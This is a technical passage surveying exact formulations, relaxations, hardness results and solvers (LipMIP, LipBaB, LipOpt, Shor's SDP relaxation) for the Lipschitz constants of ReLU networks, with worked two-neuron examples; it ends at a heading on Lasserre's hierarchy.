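A chain of two neurons shows why the equation is necessary. Let f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) on the interval from −1 to 0.5. The first neuron's output is at most 0.5, so the second neuron is off throughout and the Lipschitz constant is 0. Without the equation, the first output could be any number that is at least 0 and at least x. At x = 0.5 the solver could set it to 5, which would turn the second neuron on and give a computed Lipschitz constant of 1.

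The same constraints can describe networks without an ordinary sequence of layers. In a deep equilibrium model, the hidden state is the solution of an equation that has the state on both sides. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) encodes such models with ReLU units in this way and bounds their Lipschitz constants by semidefinite programming. Polynomial constraints suit this case because they only have to hold at the solution, so there is no need to compute layers in order.

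The objective has degree m + 1, where m is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, it contains products of three variables, one from t and one from each layer of slopes, so the problem is no longer a QCQP. Introducing a new variable for every product of a first-layer slope and a second-layer slope can restore degree 2. But two layers of 100 neurons then require 10,000 new variables and as many new equations, which Chen and colleagues consider too many for any semidefinite solver.

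Sbihi and colleagues keep the degree at 2 with far fewer variables. They follow a small perturbation through the network, layer by layer. In the notation used here, v₀ is the direction of the perturbation, v₁ = A₁v₀, and

vₖ = Aₖdiag(uₖ₋₁)vₖ₋₁

for each later layer. Every equation multiplies slopes by entries of one vector, so its degree is 2. For two layers of 100 neurons, v₁ and v₂ add 200 variables. Both reformulations have the same maximum as the original problem.

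### Why slopes of 0 and 1 are enough

The polynomial constraints leave out the fractional slopes at z = 0, but this does not change the maximum. Sbihi and colleagues prove this in two steps.

The first step is to vary one slope, u, while holding the others fixed. This slope appears in exactly one of the diagonal matrices, so the chain-rule product has the form P + uQ for fixed matrices P and Q. Norms are convex and P + uQ is affine in u, so the norm of the product is a convex function of u. Its maximum over the interval [0, 1] is therefore attained at u = 0 or u = 1. For example, if the gradient is 1 − 2u, its absolute value is 1 at both endpoints and 0 at u = 1/2.

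The second step checks that the endpoint is admissible. A fractional slope can occur only at a neuron whose pre-activation is zero, where the subdifferential also contains 0 and 1. Changing the slope does not change the input or any pre-activation, so the other constraints still hold. Repeating this for each fractional slope produces a solution whose slopes are all 0 or 1 and whose norm is at least as large as before.

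The slopes have to be changed one at a time, because the norm is generally not convex in all of them together. For example, a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers and all weights equal to 1 has gradient u₁u₂. Moving from (1/2, 1/2) in a straight line to either (1, 0) or (0, 1) lowers the gradient from 1/4 to 0. But raising u₁ alone from 1/2 to 1 increases it to 1/2, and then raising u₂ to 1 increases it to 1.

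### Exact constraints with continuous slopes

The whole subdifferential also has an exact description, which is useful for solvers that work only with continuous variables. Keep y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, let u be any number in [0, 1], and require

u(y − z) = 0, (1 − u)y = 0.

These conditions imply the earlier equation y(y − z) = 0, because multiplying the first equation by y and the second by y − z, then adding the results, cancels the terms containing u. So y is the ReLU of z, and three cases remain for the slope.

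- If z is positive, y = z. The first equation holds for any u, and the second becomes (1 − u)z = 0, so u = 1.
- If z is negative, y = 0. The second equation holds for any u, and the first becomes −uz = 0, so u = 0.
- If z = 0, then y = 0 and both equations hold for every u in [0, 1].

Each equation is a complementarity constraint, which requires the product of two nonnegative quantities to be zero. The quantities y and y − z are the positive and negative parts of the pre-activation, so at most one of them can be nonzero.

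If no later layer uses the output y, the constraints can be shortened to uz ≥ 0 and (u − 1)z ≥ 0, again with u in [0, 1]. The second inequality forces u = 1 when z is positive, the first forces u = 0 when z is negative, and u can take any value in [0, 1] when z = 0. Adding the two inequalities and halving gives (u − 1/2)z ≥ 0, the inequality of Chen and colleagues.

The sign inequality alone is not exact for continuous slopes, because it allows any slope from 1/2 to 1 when z is positive. In the two-neuron example, it would allow u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1/2 at x = 2, which would raise the maximum from 1 to 1.5. Replacing u(u − 1) = 0 with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 therefore requires replacing the sign inequality too.

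The problem is nonconvex even though its variables are continuous. At z = −1, the ReLU output y is 0 and the only admissible slope is 0. At z = 1, both are 1. The midpoint of these two solutions has z = 0 and y = 1/2, which is infeasible because ReLU(0) = 0.

### Mixed-integer forms

In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers. Declaring each slope u to be 0 or 1 makes the equation u(u − 1) = 0 unnecessary. The constraint on the product (u − 1/2)z can stay quadratic or be replaced by linear constraints.

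Jordan and Dimakis use linear constraints in LipMIP, for which they need a lower bound p and an upper bound q on each pre-activation over the region. If p is negative and q positive, the link between slope and sign is

p(1 − u) ≤ z ≤ qu.

When u = 1, this becomes 0 ≤ z ≤ q, and when u = 0, it becomes p ≤ z ≤ 0. The appendix to their paper gives a different pair of inequalities, which excludes every pre-activation strictly between −1 and 0 when p = −2 and q = 2. An implementation should use the pair above, since excluding valid inputs can push the maximum below the true constant.

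LipMIP obtains p and q by propagating boxes through the network. If a layer's input lies in a box with centre r and half-widths h, its pre-activations lie in a box with centre Ar + b and half-widths |A|h, where |A| holds the absolute values of the weights. In the two-neuron example, the input has centre 0 and half-width 2. Both pre-activations have centre −1 and half-width 2, so their bounds are −3 and 1. When a neuron's bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable and its slope is constant.

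LipMIP then builds the gradient backwards from the output weights, as backpropagation does. At each neuron it has to multiply a number w by the slope u. If w lies between known bounds α and β, four linear inequalities define the product v = uw:

αu ≤ v ≤ βu, w − β(1 − u) ≤ v ≤ w − α(1 − u).

For u = 0 the first pair forces v = 0, and for u = 1 the second pair forces v = w. The same inequalities cover the neuron outputs in the forward pass, because each output is also a product of a slope and a number, y = uz. Absolute values and maxima can be written with ReLUs as |g| = ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) and max(g, h) = g + ReLU(h − g). Finding the largest ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ gradient norm therefore becomes a mixed-integer program with a linear objective and linear constraints.

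Luo and colleagues summarise LipMIP as a search over slopes in [0, 1], but its linear constraints are exact only when each slope is restricted to 0 or 1. In the two-neuron example, fractional slopes must satisfy u₁ ≤ 1 + (x − 1)/3 and u₂ ≤ 1 + (−x − 1)/3. Adding these gives u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4/3, with equality at x = 0 when both slopes are 2/3. With looser pre-activation bounds of −30 and 10, the same calculation gives about 1.93. Restricting the slopes to 0 or 1 gives the exact answer of 1 with either set of bounds.

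Sbihi and colleagues keep the quadratic constraints, which need no bounds on the pre-activations. For each layer they require

xₖ = uₖ(Aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ), (uₖ − 1/2)(Aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ) ≥ 0,

where the products are entry by entry and each slope is 0 or 1. The first constraint replaces the three polynomial constraints for the ReLU output. They combine it with the vectors vₖ above, where the final vector v is the change in the network's outputs. The norm determines the constraint on the initial direction v₀ and the objective.

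| Norm for inputs and outputs | Constraint on v₀ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | Sum of squared entries at most 1 | Sum of squared entries of v; its square root is the bound |
| ℓ₁ | Sum of absolute entries at most 1 | Sum of absolute entries of v |
| ℓ∞ | Every entry between −1 and 1 | One absolute entry of v, which extra 0/1 variables select |

The ℓ₂ problem is already quadratic. For the other two norms, we can write the absolute value of a number a as (2λ − 1)a, where λ is 0 or 1 and (2λ − 1)a ≥ 0. This constraint has the same form as the slope constraint, and λ gives the sign of a. In the ℓ∞ problem, the selecting variables add up to 1, so exactly one output counts towards the objective. If the network has a single output, such as a score difference, no selection is needed.

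If a bound on |a| is known, the sign variables can also be replaced by linear constraints. The constraint on v₀ in the ℓ₁ problem does not need sign variables, because it is enough to add variables wⱼ with wⱼ ≥ v₀ⱼ, wⱼ ≥ −v₀ⱼ and Σwⱼ ≤ 1. The objective does need them, because without an upper limit tied to |a| the solver could raise the objective value freely.

Sbihi and colleagues expect their activation constraints to reduce the number of cases a solver has to examine. They report no numerical experiments, so their paper does not show whether the quadratic form is faster than LipMIP's linear one.

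### The interval relaxation

LipOpt, the method of Latorre and colleagues, starts from a simpler problem. It has the same objective, but the constraints are only

0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 for every layer i, and ‖t‖ ≤ 1.

This is the interval relaxation. It contains neither the input x nor the biases, so changing the biases would not change its maximum. Because it relaxes the exact problem, its maximum is still a valid upper bound.

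The advantage of this model is its generality. Latorre and colleagues derive it for differentiable activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, such as the softplus and the exponential linear unit (ELU). Their derivation excludes ReLU, but the proofs in the previous section extend the bound to it. The exact constraints require an activation function whose graph and slope have polynomial descriptions, which rules out the ELU because it contains an exponential.

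For the two-neuron example, the interval relaxation sets u₁ = u₂ = 1 and returns 2, twice the true constant. If the score difference between two classes is f(x) + 3, the margin test at x = 0 with ε = 2 passes with the exact constant but fails with the interval bound.

For a local constant, Latorre and colleagues narrow the intervals. They first compute the range of each pre-activation over the region, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once, and then evaluate the activation's slope at both ends of the range. For an ELU this can give an interval such as [0.4, 0.9]. For a ReLU, either the slope is 0, the slope is 1, or the neuron is unstable and keeps the full interval [0, 1]. In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations range from −3 to 1, so both neurons are unstable and the local version also returns 2.

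### The gain comes from the link to the input

Unlike the interval relaxation, the exact constraints restrict each slope to 0 or 1 and tie it to the input x. Restricting the slopes to 0 or 1 does not lower the maximum unless they are also tied to x. If they don't depend on x, the convexity argument above applies to every slope, so each can move to 0 or 1 without lowering the norm. The maximum over slopes in {0, 1} is then the same as the maximum over slopes in [0, 1]. In the two-neuron example, both maxima are 2, attained at (1, 1).

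The improvement has to come from excluding combinations of slopes that no input produces. Pre-activation ranges cannot do this for unstable neurons because they treat each neuron separately, whereas in the exact problem all the neurons share one input x. With one input coordinate and 10 hidden neurons, the points where neurons switch on or off divide the line into at most 11 intervals, so at most 11 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns can occur away from those points. The interval relaxation allows all 1,024 patterns.

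With many inputs, requiring all neurons to share the same x may not rule out any activation pattern. In a network with one hidden layer, the weight vectors can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons. When they are independent, Ax + b = z has a solution for every vector z, so every sign pattern occurs at some input. The interval relaxation is then exact over the whole input space, so the slope constraints cannot improve on it. The previous section described another such case, a network without biases over a region that contains the all-zero input.

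Chen and colleagues call the interval model "a lot coarser" than theirs, and Magron and Wang (2022) repeat this in a chapter of their textbook *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* based on the same work. The two-neuron example shows that this can be true for local constants, but for global constants it depends on the network. Many of the random networks on which Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches have 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons. If such a network is dense, its random weight vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so the two models have the same maximum over the whole input space. Chen and colleagues compute over a ball of radius 10 instead, so any difference between the global bounds for these networks must come from that restriction or from the relaxations used to solve the two problems.

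## Hardness proofs and exact solvers

With the exact slope constraints, finding the largest gradient is a finite search. Each unstable neuron is either on or off, so k of them allow at most 2ᵏ slope patterns. For 60 unstable neurons, that is about 10¹⁸ patterns, too many to check one by one. There is probably no efficient algorithm for this search, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input (the list of weights and biases).

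Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

### A network that encodes a graph

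NP-hardness rules out an efficient exact method but not an efficient, good approximation. Jordan and Dimakis show that approximation is also hard for networks with two hidden layers and perturbations measured in the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm. For a network with d inputs, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time.

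The proof turns any graph into a network whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant equals the size of the graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices no two of which share an edge. A good estimate of the constant would therefore also be a good estimate of that size, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

The network has one input xᵢ per vertex. Its first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1 by computing

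ψ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

A value near 1 places the vertex in the set, and a value near −1 leaves it out. The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex. If vertex i has dᵢ neighbours, its neuron has the pre-activation

zᵢ = ψ(xᵢ) − Σψ(xⱼ) − (dᵢ + 1 − ε),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j and ε is a small positive number. Since no clipped value exceeds 1 in size, zᵢ can be positive only if xᵢ is above 1 − ε and every neighbour is below −1 + ε. The neurons of two adjacent vertices are therefore never on together, and the neurons that are on always mark an independent set.

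The output is the sum of ReLU(zᵢ)/(dᵢ + 1) over all neurons i. Each active neuron contributes dᵢ + 1 gradient entries of size 1/(dᵢ + 1), whose absolute values sum to 1. Contributions from different neurons never cancel, so the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient equals the number of active neurons.

In a path of three vertices, a–b–c, the largest independent set is {a, c}. With ε = 0.5 and inputs (0.9, −0.9, 0.9), the pre-activations are 0.3, −5.2 and 0.3. The gradient is (1/2, −1, 1/2), and its ℓ₁ norm is 2, which equals the size of the set. For ℓ₁ perturbations, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input whose partial derivative is proportional to the number of active neurons.

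Relaxing the exact slope constraints can also make the bound much too large on these networks. If all n vertices are connected to each other, the largest independent set has one vertex and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The interval relaxation allows every slope in the second layer to be 1 at once. Each gradient entry is then (2 − n)/n and the norm is n − 2, so for 100 vertices the relaxed bound is at least 98 times too large.

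Jordan and Dimakis take the whole input space as the region, but the largest gradient occurs in the box where all inputs lie between −1 and 1. Their result therefore also applies to the local constant over that box, and rescaling the first-layer weights extends it to boxes of any size.

The reduction also implies that some correct upper bounds on the constant have no short proof, unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. One input with a steep enough gradient is enough to prove that the constant is at least L, and anyone can check it quickly. Deciding whether L is an upper bound, however, is coNP-complete, according to Jordan and Dimakis.

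### Few inputs, convex networks and deep networks

The construction above needs one input per vertex, so the problem might still be easy for networks with few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, the hyperplanes where the neurons switch on or off divide the input space into at most about nᵈ linear regions. Enumerating the regions and computing one gradient in each gives the exact constant. For a fixed d this takes polynomial time, but 500 neurons and 10 inputs can produce about 2.5 × 10²⁰ regions.

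A better algorithm would run in time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, where g depends only on d. Under a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no such algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, whichever ℓₚ norm is used. With two hidden layers, no such algorithm can even approximate the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor. They also show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, plain enumeration of the regions is essentially optimal.

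Convexity does not remove the difficulty either. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study the network

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ᵀx) + ⋯ + ReLU(aₙᵀx),

which has no biases and whose output weights are all 1. Its gradient is always the sum of some of the vectors aᵢ, so its Euclidean constant is at most the length of the longest such sum, v. The constant also reaches that length. At the input v/‖v‖, each ReLU is at least as large as its pre-activation and at least 0, so f is at least vᵀv/‖v‖ = ‖v‖. Since f(0) = 0, the output rises by at least ‖v‖ over a distance of 1.

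Finding the longest sum is NP-hard, and an algorithm that runs in g(d) times a fixed power of the input size is again unlikely. Such algorithms do exist for any fixed accuracy, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that their running time must grow steeply as the permitted error shrinks. The results also hold on the unit ball, because rescaling an input doesn't change the slopes.

The interval relaxation is exact for this network, since every choice of slopes gives one of the permitted sums or an average of them, but the problem is still hard. Dropping the link between slopes and inputs therefore doesn't make the maximisation easy, and a method built on the interval relaxation, such as LipOpt, has to relax the problem again to solve it efficiently.

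The difficulty of computing the constant depends on the norm. For ℓ₁ perturbations, the constant of the same network is the largest absolute entry of any sum. We can find it by adding the positive and negative entries separately in each coordinate and taking the largest total in absolute value. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the largest value of f(t) over the 2ᵈ vectors t with entries ±1. Checking all of these vectors is feasible for 10 inputs but not for 784 pixels. Froese and colleagues prove corresponding results for input-convex networks in general.

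Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard even when the network has a single input. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, start from a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and which two ReLUs can compute. Composing n copies takes 2n neurons and produces 2ⁿ linear pieces. They match intervals of equal length to the 2ⁿ true/false assignments of n logical variables, and add neurons so that the slope on each interval is proportional to the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, so it is set by the assignment that satisfies the most clauses. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the constant within a factor below 22/21, or about 1.05.

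Their main theorem concerns the solutions of quadratic programs, but its proof uses a map of the form M₁ReLU(M₂x), which is a network with one hidden layer and several outputs. The proof therefore also rules out approximating the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of such networks within a factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03.

In the table below, "even for few inputs" means that a running time of g(d) times a fixed power is also unlikely.

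| Proof | Perturbation norm | Hidden layers | Region | What no efficient algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virmaux and Scaman | ℓ₂ | 1 | Whole space | The exact constant |
| Jordan and Dimakis | ℓ₁, ℓ∞ | 2 | Whole space; also a box | A factor of d^(1−c) |
| Froese and colleagues | Every ℓₚ | 1 | Whole space | The exact constant, even for few inputs |
| Froese and colleagues | Every ℓₚ | 2 | Whole space | Any constant factor, even for few inputs |
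| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | ℓ₂ | 1, convex | Whole space or unit ball | The exact constant, even for few inputs |
| Li and colleagues, one input | All norms agree | Grows with the formula | Interval from 0 to 1 | A factor below 22/21 |
| Li and colleagues, several outputs | ℓ₂ | 1 | Whole space | A factor below √(17/16) |

The hardness proofs for the global Lipschitz constant also apply to local constants when the user may choose the region. A large enough box overlaps every linear region of the network, so an efficient method for local constants would also compute the global constant.

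### Trained networks may be easier

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that any efficient algorithm must fail on some networks, and the networks they construct encode graphs or logical formulas. The proofs don't imply that training on images produces such a network. They also describe how running time grows with network size, which doesn't determine the running time for one network with 60 neurons.

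The difficulty also depends on the size of the region. If every neuron is stable over the region, a single gradient evaluation gives the exact constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that local constants can be computed to high accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough. This is consistent with the hardness proofs, because rescaling a hard network to fit a small box also moves its kinks into the box.

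Random weights behave differently from worst-case ones. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* proves upper bounds for sufficiently wide random networks without searching over inputs. These bounds do not certify a trained network, because training changes the weights. The practical way to find out whether a particular network is hard to certify is to run an exact solver on it.

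### How LipMIP finds the maximum

LipMIP, the solver of Jordan and Dimakis, passes the mixed-integer program from the previous section to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Each unstable neuron has a 0/1 slope variable, which linear inequalities link to the sign of the pre-activation. The constants in these inequalities are the pre-activation bounds, which are large enough to make an inequality hold automatically when it shouldn't apply. The backward pass multiplies slopes by backpropagated values, and encoding these products requires a range for each value. LipMIP propagates these ranges backwards from the output weights and widens each one to include 0 after an unstable neuron.

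LipMIP maximises the sum of the absolute gradient entries for ℓ∞ perturbations and the largest absolute entry for ℓ₁ perturbations. Each entry that could have either sign needs an extra 0/1 variable, so a 784-pixel image can add hundreds of variables to those for the ReLU slopes.

The two-neuron function from the previous section,

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) on the interval [−2, 2],

shows how the search works. Its slope is u₁ + u₂ and its true constant is 1, while the interval relaxation gives 2.

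The optimiser first allows fractional slopes, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. If the solution contains a fractional slope, the optimiser creates two subproblems, one with that slope fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. This procedure is called branch and bound.

| Slopes fixed so far | Maximum with the other slopes fractional |
|---|---|
| None | 4/3 |
| u₁ = 0 | 1, with u₂ = 1 |
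| u₁ = 1 | 4/3, with u₂ = 1/3 |
| u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 | 1 |
| u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 | No solution, since x would have to be at least 1 and at most −1 |

After the first split, the subproblem u₁ = 0 has a solution without fractional slopes, so the constant is at least 1. The other subproblem still allows 4/3, so the upper bound is 4/3. After the second split, no remaining subproblem exceeds 1, so the search ends with the exact constant, 1. In a larger network, the optimiser can discard any subproblem whose maximum is below the best value found so far, along with all the slope patterns it contains.

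If the search stops at any stage, the largest maximum among the subproblems still open is a valid upper bound. However, Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts tiny constraint violations, so its results are exact only up to a numerical tolerance.

### Measured errors of faster methods

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far the estimates from faster methods are from the exact Lipschitz constant. They trained 20 networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each network, they computed ℓ∞ constants over 20 balls of radius 0.1. They also trained 20 networks with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons on synthetic data, and computed their constants over the whole unit cube. They ran all the experiments on a desktop computer.

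| Method | Time, 1s and 7s | Mean error, 1s and 7s | Time, synthetic | Mean error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional slopes) | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |

LipSDP is the tightest of the faster methods on the synthetic networks but much looser than FastLip on the digits. The comparison disadvantages LipSDP and SeqLip, because both estimate a global Euclidean constant. Jordan and Dimakis convert it to the ℓ∞ norm by multiplying by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for the digits.

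FastLip's errors give an upper limit on how much the exact slope constraints could improve on the interval relaxation in these tests. FastLip lets every unstable slope range over [0, 1] and then loses more precision by enclosing the possible gradients in boxes. With the same pre-activation bounds, the maximum of the interval relaxation lies between the exact constant and FastLip's bound, so its average error is at most 63% on the digits and 388% on the synthetic networks. It is not clear from these figures how much of FastLip's error comes from the slopes and how much from the boxes.

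LipLP keeps the link between slopes and inputs but permits fractional slopes. In the table, it improves only modestly on FastLip, and not at all for ℓ₁ perturbations on the digits, where both methods' estimates are 43% too high. The link to the input therefore helps little in this linear form until the solver starts fixing slopes at 0 or 1.

LipMIP's running times varied widely. On the digits, the standard deviation was 70 seconds, slightly more than the mean. For ℓ₁ constants over ℓ₁ balls of the same radius, the mean was 4.6 seconds. Both means are very low for a problem with up to 2⁶⁰ slope patterns, which shows that these trained networks were far from the worst case.

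Stopping the solver early saves little time unless a loose bound is acceptable. In a separate test on random networks with 16 inputs and two or more small hidden layers, the full solution took 363 seconds on average. Accepting a 100% gap between the upper bound and the best solution found cut this to 133 seconds, but the bound was 92% too high. Accepting a 10% gap gave a bound 9% too high and took 356 seconds, a saving of 2%. On synthetic-data networks, the saving at a 10% gap was 15%. Most of the time went into reducing the gap to 10%.

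### What exact values reveal about training

Computing the exact constant also lets researchers test claims about training. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons, and computed the exact constant over the unit square every 25 epochs. Both the constant and the absolute errors of the faster methods rose during training. A trend in an estimate could therefore reflect a growing error as well as a growing constant.

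Penalising the squared weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, led to a larger Lipschitz constant than training without a penalty. Training on adversarial examples gave the smallest constant. In further tests, the constant increased slightly with layer width and roughly exponentially with the number of layers. These results come from small networks on two-dimensional synthetic data, so they don't show that the effects are typical of image classifiers.

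Another experiment used 8 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 100 classes, so the margin test needs a constant for each of 99 rival classes. Solving for the rivals separately took 98 seconds on average, while one mixed-integer program for all of them took about 7 seconds. Jordan and Dimakis describe the joint bound as about 4.5 times looser. However, their formula for the separate runs takes the smallest of the rivals' constants, whereas the joint program returns the largest. A test that applies one constant to every rival needs the largest, so the factor of 4.5 overstates how much looser the joint bound is.

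### Splitting the input region

LipMIP branches on slopes, whereas *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) applies branch and bound to the input region. The algorithm bounds the pre-activations over the region, fixes the slopes of the stable neurons and lets the others range over [0, 1], which gives an upper bound on the gradient norm. It then splits the part of the region with the highest bound by the sign of an unstable neuron's pre-activation and computes new bounds for both halves. It uses linear programming to find and discard halves that contain no inputs.

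For the two-neuron function, the first bound over [−2, 2] is 2, the same as the interval relaxation's. Splitting at x = 1 leaves two intervals:

- On [−2, 1] the first neuron is off, so the slope is at most 1.
- On [1, 2] the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the slope is exactly 1.

The largest bound is now 1, and the function attains it, so the search ends. Each split restores part of the link between slopes and inputs that the interval relaxation drops. If the algorithm continues until no unstable neurons remain, it restores the whole link.

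Once all the slopes in a part are constant, the gradient there is a known vector or matrix, and its size can be measured in any norm. Bhowmick and colleagues therefore state the method for every ℓₚ norm, including the Euclidean norm, which LipMIP's linear objective cannot express. As with LipMIP, the user can stop at any desired precision and keep a valid upper bound. The number of parts still grows exponentially in the worst case, and Bhowmick and colleagues call exact computation for large networks "almost infeasible".

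*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends this algorithm from ReLU networks to other piecewise linear networks and computes both local and global constants. It argues for using exact methods to analyse the robustness of networks that work with small, sensitive datasets, where the constant needs computing only once, and to benchmark faster methods against the true value.

Another exact approach is Sbihi and colleagues' 2024 mixed-integer quadratic formulation, which covers the Euclidean norm directly but was published without numerical tests. Kuang and colleagues also list a branch-and-bound method from 2025 and a 2026 method that solves semidefinite programs within an exponential-time search. The LipMIP experiments described above stop at 120 hidden neurons. The MNIST network that Chen and colleagues certify has 500 in a single layer, but they bound its constant with a convex relaxation rather than an exact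 solver.

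## Semidefinite relaxations that turn the nonconvex problem into an upper bound

To certify a network, we need a number B that the gradient norm never exceeds. We can prove such a bound without finding the maximum by writing B minus the objective as a sum of nonnegative terms. We can search for such a proof with a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimises a linear function of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. SDPs are convex, so standard software can solve them to global optimality.

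### A bound proved by hand

The two-neuron function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is constant on [−0.5, 0.5], where both neurons are off, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. The exact problem maximises t(u₁ + u₂) subject to

uᵢ² = uᵢ, (u₁ − 1/2)(x − 1) ≥ 0, (u₂ − 1/2)(−x − 1) ≥ 0, t² ≤ 1, x² ≤ 1/4.

Let s = u₁ + u₂ and d = u₁ − u₂. Four steps give an upper bound on the objective ts.

1. Adding the two sign inequalities gives s ≤ 1 + xd.
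2. Since uᵢ² = uᵢ, we have s² + d² = 2(u₁² + u₂²) = 2s, so s² = 2s − d².
3. Together these give s² ≤ 2 + 2xd − d² = 2 + x² − (x − d)² ≤ 2 + x² ≤ 2.25.
4. The square (3t/2 − s)² is never negative. Expanding it gives ts ≤ 3t²/4 + s²/3 ≤ 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

So 1.5 is a valid but very loose upper bound. The proof only multiplies constraints by constants and uses the fact that squares of linear expressions are nonnegative. Shor's relaxation finds the best bound that a proof of this form can give.

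### Shor's relaxation

We collect the variables in a vector v = (1, x, u₁, u₂, t). The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two variables, so the objective and all the constraints are linear in its entries. This matrix is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Shor's relaxation keeps the linear constraints and the semidefiniteness but drops the rank condition, which leaves an SDP.

Every positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its top left corner equals E(vvᵀ), the matrix of average products of the entries of some random vector v. The relaxation therefore requires the constraints to hold only on average. On [−0.5, 0.5], the following mixture is feasible.

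| Probability | x | Slopes (u₁, u₂) | t | t(u₁ + u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | (1, 1) | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| 1/8 | 1 | (1, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/8 | −1 | (0, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Half of the time, both neurons are on at x = 0, where both should be off. Some inputs lie outside the region, and t sometimes exceeds 1. But the mixture is feasible for the relaxation because x² averages 1/4, t² averages 1, and both sign products average 0. The objective averages 1.5. The proof above also holds for averages, so the value of Shor's relaxation is 1.5.

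On [−2, 2], the true constant is 1, and we can find the value with a short calculation. Swapping the neurons and reversing the sign of x leaves the problem unchanged, so we can average any solution with its mirror image. The averaged solution has E(x) = 0, the same average u for both slopes, and E(u₁x) = −E(u₂x) = p.

- The sign inequalities become p ≥ u − 1/2.
- The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E(xd)² ≤ E(x²)E(d²). Since E(xd) = 2p and E(x²) ≤ 4, E(d²) is at least p².
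- From s² = 2s − d² it follows that E(s²) = 4u − E(d²), which is at most 4u − (u − 1/2)² when u is at least 1/2.
- E(s²) is also at least E(s)² = 4u². The last two bounds are compatible only if 5(u − 1/2)² ≤ 1, so u is at most 1/2 + 1/√5.

The objective E(ts) is at most the square root of E(s²), because E(t²) ≤ 1. The upper bound on E(s²) increases with u and equals 4u² at the largest possible u. For this u, the maximum of the objective is therefore 2u = 1 + 2/√5, or about 1.89, which is attained by a mixture that satisfies every step with equality.

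The interval relaxation gives 2 on this region, so Shor's relaxation achieves only about a ninth of the improvement possible with the exact constraints. The linear constraints of LipMIP, with fractional slopes, give 4/3. On [−0.5, 0.5], computing the range of each pre-activation beforehand shows that both neurons are off, and even the interval relaxation then gives the correct value, 0. Without these ranges, the value of Shor's relaxation falls only to √2, even if the region shrinks to the single input x = 0.

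The value also depends on how we write the exact problem. Since the slopes are never negative here, we could fix t = 1 from the start without changing the true maximum. On [−0.5, 0.5], Shor's relaxation then gives 1 + 1/√5, or about 1.45, instead of 1.5.

### Binary slopes don't help at first order

Shor's relaxation has the same value if we weaken u² = u to u² ≤ u, which also allows slopes between 0 and 1. The relaxation replaces u² with a diagonal entry of the matrix variable, and this entry appears in no other linear constraint and not in the objective. If the entry is below u in some solution, we can raise it to u without changing the objective value. The matrix stays positive semidefinite because we have only increased a diagonal entry, so the new solution is feasible for the relaxation with u² = u.

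Shor's relaxation therefore also relaxes a weaker problem, in which each slope u can be any number in [0, 1] that satisfies (u − 1/2)z ≥ 0. That problem allows a slope of 1/2 at every input. Its maximum is 1 on [−0.5, 0.5], with both slopes at 1/2, and 1.5 on [−2, 2]. The bound from Shor's relaxation can't be lower than these values, however accurately we solve it.

### Lasserre's hierarchy

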